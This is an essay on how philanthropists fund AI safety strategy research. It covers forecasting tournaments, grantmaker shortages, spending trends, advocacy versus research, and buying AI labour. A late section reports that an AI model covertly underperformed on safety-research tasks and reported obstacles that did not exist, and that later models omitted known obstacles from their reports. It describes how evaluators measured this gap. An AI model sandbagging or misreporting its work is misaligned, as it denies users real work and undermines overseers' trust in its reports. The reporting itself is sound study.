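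### Looking for the source of the disagreement

The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed especially strongly about AI. The concerned group, all experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. Each participant spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. Karger thought that by the end they understood one another's arguments, which makes poor communication a less convincing explanation for their disagreement than it was for the disagreement in the XPT.

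He had hoped that they disagreed about events in the next few years, which would soon show who was right. Participants said how much they would change their estimates if various events happened by 2030. Their estimates had started about 25 percentage points apart, and they expected the best of these questions to narrow that gap by only about one point.

One question was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would conclude that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics said this would raise their estimate from 0.1 to 1 per cent, but gave it only about a 1 per cent chance. Multiplying the 0.9-point rise by that chance gives about 0.009 of a percentage point. A question that one side expects to be very informative can therefore look nearly worthless to the other.

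The two groups agreed more than their headline estimates suggest. Both thought AI would probably exceed human performance in nearly all economically relevant work by 2100. The concerned group gave a 40 per cent chance to a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next 1,000 years, and the sceptics gave 30 per cent. Much of their disagreement was about timing, and Karger thought deeper differences in worldview, such as over how well regulators respond to new dangers, also contributed.

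### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but that experts did better on AI. Across four tests of AI ability, experts had given an average probability of 24.6 per cent to what happened, compared with 9.7 per cent for superforecasters. For example, experts gave an 8.6 per cent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did, while superforecasters gave 2.3 per cent.

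These four outcomes give a funder some reason to prefer specialists for forecasts of AI progress, although four related outcomes are a small sample and both groups badly underestimated that progress. They give much less reason to trust the specialists' estimates of extinction risk, because forecasters' short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk.

The results also show that a funder can't use just any outsiders. Educated members of the public did far worse than superforecasters or experts, and their estimates of extinction risk fell by about six orders of magnitude when the institute asked for odds instead of percentages. Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat a simple formula that extended the current trend, partly because many of the questions were about things that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy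 considerably, but there was still no good evidence that it beat the trend. Before paying for a tournament, a funder should therefore compare it with a trend line, which is free.

### Which questions to put to a tournament

A good question for a tournament would be whether Congress will give CAISI at least $20 million in its next annual budget. The answer will be public within about a year, and it matters to anyone planning how the US government should test AI models. Suppose one forecaster says 70 per cent and another says 20 per cent. If CAISI gets the money, a common rule that squares each forecaster's error gives scores of 0.09 and 0.64, where lower is better. The organisers can pay forecasters by formula without judging their reasoning, and after enough such questions the organisers will know which forecasters to ask again.

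This method works much less well for the question of whether slowing AI development would reduce the risk of extinction. The world will either slow down or not, and nobody will see what would have happened otherwise. Metaculus faced a milder version of this problem in a $20,000 tournament on long-term trends. It awarded prizes for accuracy on questions one and three years ahead, and for the quality of the analysis on questions 10, 30 and 100 years ahead. Funders can award prizes for analysis of a slowdown in the same way, but they then need judges who understand the subject, as Open Philanthropy did.

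Decision-makers may mainly want the analysis behind a forecast. Karger said that American intelligence agencies made little use of accurate crowd forecasts, partly because officials wanted to examine the reasons as well as the number. Researchers can use the numbers more directly. Matt Clancy already needed a probability to assess whether faster scientific progress is worth its dangers, and he drew on the XPT's forecasts in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

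## Grantmakers, donors and competing uses of the money

Workshops, fellowships and forecasting tournaments all need a funder, who is usually spending someone else's money. A donor commits a sum to a foundation or fund. A grantmaker there finds, assesses and recommends a project, and the donor or a senior colleague approves the grant. The grantee then hires people and starts work. Even when donors commit a great deal to AI safety, it can be a year or more before any of it reaches a researcher.

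80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* describes grantmakers who look for founders at conferences, publish calls for proposals, or think up an organisation and recruit somebody to run it. Once they have a proposal, they talk to people who have worked with the applicant, suggest changes, and decide whether to fund all of it, part of it, or a first stage with more money later if that goes well. Julian Hazell, then a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), thought the think tank IAPS would be good at teaching practical policy skills. IAPS had already considered starting a fellowship, and his advice and a grant persuaded it to go ahead.

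### Where the money waits

Money can go unspent in the foundation's own account because nobody has time to investigate proposals. Muehlhauser, now a managing director at Coefficient, has told applicants that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in grants in their first year. If the foundation hires one fewer grantmaker, he wrote, "those millions will just sit in an account for another year".

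Money can also sit unspent while funding decisions are pending. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which distributes money mainly from the investor Jaan Tallinn, closed applications for its main 2026 round on 22 April and published its recommendations on 30 September. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), the head of the company that runs the process admitted that confusion had delayed decisions, and that some projects its evaluators had recommended would not get their money through the company.

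Universities add a further delay. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) includes estimates of the field's spending by Seb Farquhar, who assumed that people who won FLI grants in 2015 spent none of the money that year, 37 per cent in 2016, 31 per cent in 2017 and the rest later. FHI's hiring freeze was a much worse case of delay caused by a university.

Donors who wait still earn interest on their money, and Christiano expected them to find better projects. But some projects need a quick decision. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient, recalled two researchers who were leaving a major AI company and wanted to start an organisation. Both had other job offers, and she thought a slower decision would probably have lost the pair. Waiting also makes less sense for a donor who expects the most important decisions about AI to be made within a few years.

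### Spending since 2014

Nobody has published one consistent series of spending on AI safety. These figures come from several counts, and their definitions differ:

| Year | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Groups working explicitly on existential risk from AI, including companies |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | The same |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | The same |
| 2017 | $9–10.5 million | The same; Farquhar's forecast was $10.5 million, and later writers usually give about $9 million |
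| 2019 | about $40 million | Spending by the effective altruism movement |
| 2022 | about $117 million | Grants by the four main funders |
| 2025 | about $566 million | Grants by the funders in Manifund's table |
| 2026 | about $1.85 billion | What the same table expects for the full year |

The last two rows add up Manifund's figures for each funder, many of which are best guesses. The totals count some money twice because funders give to one another. The 2026 total also includes $1 billion that Coefficient has allocated to catastrophic risks in general, not only AI. Even so, philanthropists gave far more in 2025 than the whole field spent in 2016.

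Spending also rises faster than the amount of work. Farquhar put the cost of a safety researcher at an AI company at about $300,000 a year, and noted that someone who moved from a lightly funded non-profit to OpenAI might cost ten times as much. Such a move would raise total spending without adding anyone to the field.

Farquhar's is the only one of these counts that reports strategy research separately. In 2014 about half of spending went to FHI, which mostly did strategy, and half to MIRI's technical research, so strategy received roughly $0.9 million. In 2016 total spending doubled while strategy budgets grew by about 20 per cent, so strategy's share of the total fell by two-fifths.

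Farquhar thought non-technical work had probably fallen behind because it was harder to say how to train people for it. That fits Christiano's view that people were scarce. But donors' choices mattered too, because the FLI grants had mostly expanded technical research.

The closest recent figure for strategy funding covers AI governance, a broader category that includes strategy. The director of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an advocacy group in Washington, wrote in 2025 that Open Philanthropy alone gave more than $100 million a year to governance. He was arguing that the foundation spent this money badly, and he didn't say how much went to strategy. Donors therefore can't tell from the public totals whether strategy research is well funded.

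### The FTX collapse and the dependence on one foundation

By 2021 some parts of the field had more money than people knew how to use. Two cryptocurrency donors gave MIRI $19.6 million that year, about 49 times the total of its record fundraiser in 2013. Open Philanthropy was struggling to find enough good grants to make in AI governance. A LessWrong post that year relayed second-hand reports that donors would happily spend more on AI safety but lacked research groups, training programmes and people to vet proposals.

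Others still needed money. A researcher replied that university safety labs lacked computing power and engineers, and that some of their projects had been waiting for more than a year.

FTX's Future Fund was briefly another large source of funding. It started in February 2022 and had awarded about $32 million to AI safety by August, more than four times what SFF gave in the whole year. Its grants included $250,000 for AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers. After FTX went bankrupt in November, many people who had received money since 11 August had to return it, because the bankruptcy process could reclaim recent payments. An organisation that had hired staff relying on such a grant could then run short of money.

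The Future Fund's collapse left the field much more dependent on Open Philanthropy, which gave about $73 million to AI safety in 2022, or 62 per cent of the $117 million from the four main funders. Without the Future Fund's grants, Open Philanthropy's share would have been 86 per cent. It also supplied about 40 per cent of the income of the Long-Term Future Fund, one of the other two main funders.

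According to Manifund's figures, Coefficient's share was about 72 per cent in 2025 and should fall to about 54 per cent in 2026 as other funders grow. That fall overstates how far the sources of money have diversified. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for much of Coefficient's giving, is providing $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round. He is also one of the first funders of Lightcone Commons, a new scheme in which part-time evaluators advise several donors.

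When one foundation provides most of the money, its refusal can end a project. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) failed to win support from most of the large AI safety funders and stopped operating in 2025. The funders may have been right about CAIP, but few other donors could test their judgement by funding it themselves. A dominant donor can also overrule its own grantmakers. Good Ventures, the Moskovitz family's foundation, has stopped funding some causes that Coefficient Giving used to support.

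Total giving reached a record in 2025, but a strategist without an employer could still have struggled to find funding that year. The Long-Term Future Fund typically made small grants to individuals and new projects, and its median grant in the AI safety era was only $23,000. It gave $5–6 million a year until 2024, but its public records list only $1.2 million for 2025. In August 2026 its managers announced that it was closing, partly because its parent organisation had found grants to individuals and for policy-related work awkward to handle.

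### Thirty to sixty grantmakers

In March 2026, shortly after leaving Coefficient, Hazell estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people worldwide worked full-time on investigating and recommending AI safety grants. Including programme leaders, advisers and people in related jobs raised his estimate to 70 to 90. He said he had low confidence in these numbers and had spent about 20 minutes on them. These people had directed hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, and he expected the total to pass $1 billion in 2026.

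Dividing Manifund's totals by Hazell's estimate gives $9–19 million per grantmaker in 2025 and $31–62 million in 2026. Staff numbers have grown more slowly than the money. Coefficient's programme staff working on catastrophic risks grew by a factor of 2 to 2.5 between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, while its AI grants grew more than fourfold.

Hazell thought that funders were missing good opportunities as a result. At Coefficient, he had regularly seen plausibly fundable proposals rejected or left waiting too long because nobody had time to assess them properly. The governance team had also paused its open call for proposals, partly so that staff could seek out projects themselves, and it had a steady supply of unexplored ideas.

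His evidence is mostly his own experience, and he was recruiting people into his profession. The 80,000 Hours article reports similar complaints from several funders, but Coefficient is 80,000 Hours' main funder and used to employ the article's writer. The article also warns that a proposal other funders have passed over may have a flaw they noticed. Nobody has published a list of the missed projects, so outsiders cannot judge how good they were or how many concerned strategy.

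In a small experiment in 2026, the constraint was money rather than reviewers' time. A scheme called grantmaking.ai had $1 million to give away and received 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91 of them, but the money covered only 33. At least 58 endorsed projects therefore went without a grant from that round. Funding them at the average award of about $30,000 would have cost another $1.8 million.

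The number of full-time grantmakers needed also depends on how funders organise the work. SFF gives about 40 part-time "speculators" budgets of $400,000–500,000 each, from which they can approve grants quickly. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund expects to give away $40 million in 2026 with roughly one full-time employee. These examples show that a fund can distribute money without a large permanent staff, though they don't prove that the decisions are good.

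Suppose a strategy researcher becomes a grantmaker and directs $30 million in a year, 90 per cent of which would soon have gone to equally good projects anyway. The other $3 million would pay for ten researchers at CSET's cost of about $300,000 each. The field would gain ten researchers and lose one, provided that the ten exist and would take the jobs. If suitable strategists are as rare as Flynn believed, finding them would take the grantmaker the whole year.

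### What experience a grantmaker needs

A reader asked Hazell why funders didn't simply hire more of the bright young people who want to work for EA charities. He answered that Coefficient had little trouble attracting them but lacked people with about six or more years' experience who could manage others and work out a strategy for a whole area. A manager can review a researcher's paper before publication, but a busy manager can't easily check a junior colleague's judgement about whether a founder deserves $2 million. Foundations are therefore slow to hire and to let new staff make decisions on their own. He also thought Coefficient had probably hired too slowly.

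Another reader wanted funders to pay for grantmaking fellowships and to train so many people that some would occasionally have no money to allocate. An idle grantmaker's salary is small compared with the tens of millions of dollars that can go unallocated when there are too few grantmakers. But the fellows would need supervision from experienced people, who are already scarce.

CAIP's director thought AI safety funders had the wrong kind of experience. He looked through the public biographies of grantmakers at five large funders and found essentially nobody who had made grants outside the effective altruism movement. He wanted the funders to hire at least ten people from mainstream philanthropy and at least ten political advocates, and to publish the criteria they used to score applications.

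He had spent five years helping American counties award grants for homelessness services. In the scheme he described, a programme could earn up to 3 points for enrolling clients in health insurance and up to 8 for providing as many flats as it had promised, so applicants could roughly predict their scores. CAIP, by contrast, never learned how many meetings with officials or changes to legislation its funders expected.

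He also argued that AI safety grantmakers could not have learned good methods by trial and error, because they rarely find out whether a governance grant worked. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff likewise note that some of the dangers the movement worries about may appear only in the future, which limits useful feedback on its strategies.

This lack of feedback also weakens the case for copying mainstream methods. An official can count flats, but counting papers is a poor way to measure whether anyone understands arms races better, and awarding points for papers would encourage researchers to write more of them. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund told CAIP's director that cost-effectiveness was so hard to estimate that the fund mostly relied on qualitative judgement. Its managers scored each application from −5 to +5 and funded those whose average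 passed a threshold, but they had no detailed rules for choosing a score.

The director would have let grantmakers overrule the scores if they explained why. Even imperfect written criteria would help applicants aim their proposals and help funders notice their own habits. Most of these funders had turned him down, so he had an obvious grievance, but his proposal is easy enough to try.

### Pledges from Anthropic and OpenAI

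AI companies may soon provide far more money than all these funders together. 80,000 Hours cites a forecast by Nan Ransohoff that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI, could give away $37–100 billion a year once both companies have gone public. That sum covers every cause, including medicine and poverty. 80,000 Hours guesses that philanthropists had given AI safety less than $5 billion in total by the middle of 2026.

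Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Such a pledge sets no timetable and reserves no money for AI safety. Much of the wealth is in shares, whose value can change before anyone sells them. Manifund's table has no separate row for gifts from Anthropic's staff, although some of these gifts may already pass through the funders it lists.

The OpenAI Foundation has begun to pay out. Its figures show how much the answer depends on what one counts:

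- It aimed to invest more than $1 billion across its programmes within a year.
- By late September 2026 it had announced commitments of $815 million.
- It had approved grant agreements worth more than $750 million.
- It had paid out nearly $200 million.

So recipients had received about a quarter of the announced sum, and these figures include money for work on curing diseases. In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", its name for work on AI's dangers. By 1 November it had not published a list of recipients. Manifund could find only three named members of the AI resilience team, and no way for AI safety groups to apply. The team focuses on biological and cyber threats, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people, so strategy research may get little of the money.

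If 5 per cent of the forecast $37–100 billion went to AI safety, and a twentieth of that to strategy research, strategists would receive about $93–250 million a year. At CSET's cost per employee, this would pay for roughly 310 to 830 people. CAIP's director counted only about 200 full-time AI governance researchers in the United States in 2025, and many of them did not work on strategy. Under these assumptions, donors would quickly need more researchers and grantmakers before they could use more money well.

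Money from AI companies also creates a conflict of interest for strategists, who may have to advise that these companies slow down or accept strict regulation. The field's donors have long had ties to the industry. Campos and Schiff write that Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, then MIRI's leading donor, who became the company's first investor.

Some funders now try to avoid conflicts of interest involving AI companies. The Astralis Foundation, Hazell's new employer, refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. Coefficient invests in some AI companies, but by default it gives the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation to avoid profiting from the policies its grantees recommend.

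### When researchers try to please funders

In the 2021 LessWrong discussion about turning money into AI safety, one commenter thought that nobody yet knew what good work in the field looked like. The commenter argued that if donors spent heavily anyway, they would mostly reward people for looking good to whoever makes the funding decisions. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people aim at it. If a foundation likes proposals with forecasts, for instance, applicants will add them even when their questions don't need any, and the foundation will find it harder to tell who had a good reason to include them.

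Another participant described feeling this pressure. People in the field said they wanted textbooks and courses, but researchers needed new research to win their next grant, so this participant kept dropping teaching projects that might have mattered more. Some grantmakers told 80,000 Hours that they found it hard to trust compliments from applicants. Hazell had met less dishonesty than he expected, but researchers can adjust their plans to a funder's taste without being dishonest.

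The commenter who gave the warning agreed that funders could avoid much of the problem by backing many small teams with different approaches, and thought there was probably still room to do more of this. The danger, in their view, came from trying to add much more money. Another commenter argued that scarce funding makes the problem worse, because applicants learn from every rejection to imitate whatever won. With a universal basic income, they said, people would have no funder to please and could work on whatever seemed best to them.

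Variety among the funders matters as much as the number of grants. Suppose an unusual but good idea has a 10 per cent chance of appealing to any one grantmaker. If twenty grantmakers judge independently, the chance that at least one will fund it is about 88 per cent. If all twenty share the same taste, it stays at 10 per cent. Independent judgement also makes it more likely that someone will fund a bad idea. A useless paper does little harm, but a careless campaign can turn politicians against the whole subject, so funders have more reason to insist on agreement before they pay for advocacy.

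Small grants can limit researchers' independence. A researcher on a one-year grant must impress a funder again within months, while one with five years of money can ignore funders for most of that time. Funders who want independent thinking should therefore keep grants varied, but not necessarily short.

BlueDot Impact, an AI safety training organisation, now makes small grants on a scale that nobody attempted in 2021. By 1 November 2026 it had made 1,276 grants, nearly all of them in 2026, at an average of about $7,200. It decides on its smallest awards in about five days. Some participants in the 2021 discussion would have welcomed this, including one who wanted funders to give to almost anyone who honestly wanted to help and expected people to forget the mediocre results. Another doubted that people would forget them, because researchers judge work partly by its popularity and the approval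 of well-known colleagues, and applicants can aim for popularity and approval too.

### Whether advocacy should come first

Several critics now think advocacy is scarcer than research, which makes it harder to meet Shulman's old demand that strategy research beat the alternatives. CAIP's director used public biographies to count the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates in American AI governance in 2025, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. He left out his own staff of ten, and counting them as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1.

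He compared advocates to carpenters and researchers to surveyors, because a surveyor is very useful to a thousand carpenters but nearly useless to one. Research on AI policy likewise has an effect only when somebody takes it to a government. If each extra researcher makes every advocate 1 per cent more effective, then with 56 advocates a researcher adds the equivalent of 0.56 of an advocate, and the field should hire an advocate instead. With 500 advocates, the same researcher adds the equivalent of five.

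This view ranks strategy research especially low. It places advocates one step from government action, people who draft laws two steps away, commentators on proposed policies three, and writers of general analysis four. The director criticised a 73-page RAND paper on extinction because its main recommendations were for further research. In December 2024, he had met staff from at least five congressional offices who were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers, which he could tell them without any new theory.

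The head of CeSIA, a French AI safety think tank, made a similar case in 2026, arguing that companies and governments were failing to adopt even cheap, well-known precautions and that political will was the scarce input. He wanted at least as many advocates as researchers, and perhaps three times as many. Of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI, fewer than 1 per cent explicitly discussed existential risk. A reader who checked the submissions with an AI model found that about 7 per cent raised the wider worry of losing control of AI.

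To show how much political will could achieve, he cited estimates by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research. Greenblatt had put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45 per cent if the world carried on roughly as it was, and 7 per cent under a strong international agreement. In the discussion, Greenblatt said that he now expected a smaller improvement. The head of CeSIA then raised the 7 per cent figure to 19, which reduced the estimated benefit of an agreement from 38 percentage points to 26. The case for advocacy depends on these estimates, which are one person's judgements but come from strategy research.

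Some evidence suggests that advocacy works. According to the head of CeSIA, one employee of the campaign group ControlAI brought together Canadian members of parliament from several parties, who signed a public statement and prompted hearings on superintelligence. The hearings have not yet reduced any risk, though, and persuasion is usually slow. The CeSIA head noted that even a careful ten-minute doorstep conversation with a voter moves attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. He took this as a reason to hire more advocates, who could repeat the message, but it also means that each advocate may achieve little.

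Defenders of research replied that advocates need precautions worth asking for. One reader doubted that the known ones were good enough. Another feared that a campaign for today's safety tests could do harm if future AI systems kept learning after their release and made the tests obsolete. The head of CeSIA answered that using the precautions is the best way to learn whether they work, since it would produce incident reports and test results that researchers now lack.

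In an earlier debate, one participant argued that progress in AI had created a great deal of political will at no cost, and that the best use anyone found for it was a deeply flawed 2023 proposal for a six-month pause in AI development. Another participant replied that the field had also lacked relationships with the people who could have acted on a better proposal.

The comparison with carpenters assumes that the building is worth putting up. Suppose that a policy has a 60 per cent chance of doing good and a 40 per cent chance of doing equal harm. Each advocate achieves an average of 0.2 units of good (0.6 minus 0.4). If research raises the chance of choosing the right side to 80 per cent, each achieves 0.6 units. The research triples the total good, whereas doubling the number of advocates would only double it. But if the policy already has a 95 per cent chance of doing good, even perfect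 research adds only 11 per cent to the total, and hiring more advocates is a better use of the money.

Whistleblower protection is probably close to the second case. Slowing AI development looked more like the first in 2021, when Muehlhauser found that experts disagreed about whether it would reduce the risk. The head of CeSIA accepts part of this. He wants to fund research that could prove his own strategy wrong, and thinks that open questions need more study. So the next dollar should go to strategy research when an important decision depends on a question that researchers have a realistic chance of answering. Much existing work would not meet that condition, including studies that only recommend further research.

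The answer also depends on who is giving. An Anthropic employee argued that research charities had plenty of money but lobbying groups were still short of it. American law limits how much lobbying charities can do, and large foundations face restrictions of their own, so groups that lobby heavily usually rely on other donors. An individual who can fund lobbying may therefore do more good that way than by giving to research that a foundation would have funded anyway. A foundation that can't fund lobbying has to compare strategy research with the other things it can fund, or with saving the money for later.

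## Paying for AI labour in place of researchers

All the spending described so far has paid people to do the research. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at Open Philanthropy, told Rob Wiblin in an October 2025 interview for 80,000 Hours that more than 80 per cent of the foundation's grant money went on salaries. She said that within a few years most of it might go on AI instead. The foundation would buy access to AI models, or rent the chips to run them, and use the models for much the same mix of research, policy analysis and advocacy.

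If AI systems could do strategy research well, much of the dispute between Christiano and Muehlhauser would disappear. A funder who wanted twice as many researchers could run twice as many copies of a model, without training anyone or outbidding another employer. The supply of research labour would be very elastic as long as there were enough chips. Someone would still have to choose the research questions and decide whether to trust the results.

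Suppose a specialist works 1,600 hours a year and needs 20 hours per report to set the question and check the result. That specialist can handle 80 reports a year. If each report takes a person 400 hours to write, 20 full-time researchers could write all 80. Replacing them with AI could save a lot of money, but the field would still get only 80 checked reports. If setting the question and checking the result took 200 hours, it would get eight. The value of AI labour therefore depends on how good the work is and how quickly someone can check it, and both vary widely between tasks.

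### Gathering data

AI systems are already very useful for finding and organising information. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), the forecaster Robert de Neufville estimated that a language model can do in half an hour research and analysis that would take him a week. A system at Preseen, an AI forecasting company he works with, read Amharic election results in PDFs from Ethiopia's election board and monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans.

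This is close to the data collection that Muehlhauser wanted to pay effective altruists for in 2013. A model could search old budgets for spending on AI research in each decade since the 1960s, and a person could check a sample of the figures against the documents. De Neufville, who has a connection to a company that sells such systems, noted that they still can't read some web pages that people can. Epoch AI's finding that no leading model met its standard for an employee is also a reason for caution. Still, money can now buy much more of this work than it could in 2013.

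### Forecasting

The best evidence that AI can match skilled people on questions about the world comes from forecasting. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters from Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question. This is a statistical tie, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large between equally good teams about 94 per cent of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

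Other comparisons give similar results. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI systems were probably forecasting as well as superforecasters on that test. In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The best human forecasters may still be slightly better, because four of the ten professionals in Wilson's comparison individually beat every bot.

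The choice of bots mattered a lot. A team of all 274 bots scored 12 points per question worse than the professionals, so a funder who bought forecasts from bots at random would have done badly. This mistake is easy to avoid in forecasting, because anyone can look up which bots have done well. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes how developers also give their systems snapshots of old data, test them on questions that now have answers, and adjust the instructions until the forecasts improve.

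Strategy researchers can use this method only for the parts of their work that events soon settle. For example, one Metaculus Cup question was about whether American states or EU countries would restrict the building of data centres, which a strategist might well want to know. But superintelligence has never been developed, so there are no past cases to practise on, and a buyer would have to wait 14 years to score an AI system's forecast about 2040.

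### Drafting reports

The summary of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, which Claude Opus 4.6 mostly wrote, shows how AI drafting can work. The model only had to describe survey answers and memos that people had already produced. The organisers had the answers, so they could check the survey figures quickly.

The memos were harder to check than the figures. To confirm that attendees broadly agreed about the talent shortage, an organiser would have to read all the memos on the subject, which is much of the work the model was supposed to save.

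A report with new arguments is harder still to check. Cotra explained that AI models have become good at programming partly because developers can train them on whether the code runs, a signal that is hard to fake. For a policy paper, the signal might be whether a reader looks at it and clicks a thumbs-up button, which trains the model to write papers that readers like. If readers can't tell a sound argument about arms races from a fluent one, the model may learn to write fluent arguments whether or not they are sound.

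### Choosing what to investigate

The AI results that sound most relevant to strategy research are about research taste, the ability to choose good problems, design experiments and interpret the results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested experiment design and interpretation on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model under test decided which experiments to run and drew conclusions from them, while a separate AI agent wrote the code so that programming skill wouldn't affect the comparison. Twenty-four human experts did the same job, at least two on each problem, and the best human attempt set the standard.

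Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, meaning it reached the same score with about 43 per cent of the computing. It cost roughly a thirtieth as much per attempt as the experts did. The efficiency estimate is based on only eight problems, and its 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. The rate of improvement depends on the measure. Efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the final scores suggest a doubling time of nearly 15 months.

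A funder could sensibly pay an AI system to direct the experiments for these problems. But in the test, the AI was given the problem, and each experiment produced a result within a few hours or days. In strategy work, choosing the problem is often the hardest part, and a strategist trying to work out whether an AI treaty would hold has no experiment to run.

Anthropic came closer to testing that choice with TASTE, a set of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers had judged which proposal in each pair was better. In August 2026, Anthropic's model Fable 5 picked the same proposal as the researchers 60 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and Anthropic estimated that another human researcher would agree 77 per cent of the time.

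Even experts found these judgements difficult. Their initial preferences matched those of other researchers only 53 per cent of the time. Agreement rose to 68 per cent after Anthropic had them discuss their scores and dropped the judgements they were unsure of. Agreement with experts is also an imperfect measure of quality, since they could all be wrong. And the proposals were for empirical research, where people can learn from past successes. Experts probably disagree more about strategy, given how little Muehlhauser's veterans agreed on in 2021.

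### Clarifying vague questions

An AI system that could do disentanglement research would relieve the shortage that Flynn described. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) built three tests of the kind of argument people use in philosophy and in thinking about the future of AI. They built them because much of the work that might help humanity manage AI produces answers that no practical experiment can check. These tests are closer to strategy research than forecasting or TasteVal are.

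A high score on such an index would be good evidence that a model can follow and criticise an argument, such as one about whether AI systems would seek power. It would be weaker evidence that the model could produce Garfinkel's missing taxonomy of AI scenarios, because nobody has yet written down the arguments for the model to criticise.

Cotra suggested a more direct test: tracking how well AI can do the work that grantees already do. One of her examples was Forethought, a research organisation that mostly studies strategy questions, such as how to prevent the operators of an obedient AI from seizing power, how countries might share the resources of space, and how to avoid locking in today's values. A funder could give a model the brief for a finished Forethought paper, then ask the researchers to compare the model's paper with the original without knowing which was which. The funder would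 have to ensure that the model had no access to the original, and whoever wrote the brief would already have done some of the disentangling.

Cotra did not give results for Forethought, but she said that friends who did machine-learning research all day were getting large speed-ups from AI. It was much worse at her own work, which included grant decisions and what she called "weird thinking". She expected AI to be less useful as tasks became less like programming, and worried that it might not become good at moral philosophy, negotiation or policy design by default. Models have improved a lot since October 2025, as the forecasting results show, but the evidence from 2026 still fits the pattern she described, with AI helping more on tasks closer to programming.

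### Work that falls short without notice

A buyer who can't judge research may also fail to notice when an AI system has done less than it could. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra sometimes abandoned working solutions on safety research tasks or reported obstacles that did not exist. One researcher worked on a project with Astra for several days without progress, then switched to another model and made rapid progress.

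To test this, OpenAI built pairs of programming tasks. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, the code in each pair was technically the same, and OpenAI changed only the names, comments and documentation. One version looked like safety research and the other like research to make AI more capable. Astra completed about 16 per cent of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the capability version and about 10 per cent in the safety version, without telling the user that it was holding back. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

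Refusals account for little of the gap. When OpenAI left out the attempts in which Astra openly refused, the gap was still 5 percentage points. It shrank to 0.75 points only after OpenAI also removed every attempt in which Astra's written reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. This fits Marcus Williams's explanation, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, that Astra treats the tasks as dubious but does not openly refuse them. OpenAI found no evidence of a strategy to hold back safety research. Telling Astra to be careful made the gap 50 per cent larger.

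These were programming tasks, so they don't show that Astra would do the same on a strategy paper. But many subjects in strategy research could raise similar doubts, such as how an AI might seize power or which governments could stop it, and the shortfall would be much harder to see. OpenAI's staff could recognise a working solution and use the hidden marking scheme to measure how much was missing. A donor who gets a competent 30-page report on AI takeover has no list of the considerations a better report would have included.

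Suppose a strategist asks a model to look for objections to a treaty, and it finds six of the ten that matter. Its report may be accurate in every sentence and still lead the reader to support a bad treaty. Checking the six objections won't reveal the other four. Someone has to think about the treaty independently, or give the same question to several models and compare the results. Using several models is cheap and would probably catch a problem that only one of them has, but it would miss an objection that they all overlook.

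Newer models have not removed the problem. According to the OpenAI document quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. Buying strategy research from AI models also adds to the conflict of interest that donations from AI companies create, since the same companies make the best models.

### Saving for a period of better AI labour

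If AI labour will soon be much better and cheaper, donors have a new version of Christiano's reason to wait. Cotra considered whether Open Philanthropy should have billions of dollars ready for "crunch time", the period when AI is rapidly speeding up AI research itself. She thought that, by default, the world might then have about 12 months before superintelligence that nobody could control. The foundation would spend the money very quickly on AI labour to work on defences against pandemics and cyberattacks, better collective decisions and AI safety research.

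The plan needs a period of at least six months or so in which AI is powerful enough to help and still controllable, and people have to notice that the period has begun. AI also has to be good at the relevant work, since a system that excelled only at improving other AI systems would not help with a treaty. Cotra's partial answer was that people could direct such a system to train better models for philosophy or policy.

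Buying the labour might be difficult too. A company with a large lead might keep its best model to itself, or charge a very high price because it wanted the chips for its own research. Cotra expected competition to keep good models for sale, at least at first. A foundation can protect itself against high prices by owning chips or shares in companies that make them. If the price of computing and the value of the shares both triple, the foundation can still afford as much computing as before. Its own procedures are another obstacle, since a grant proposal could pass through up to four layers of approval.

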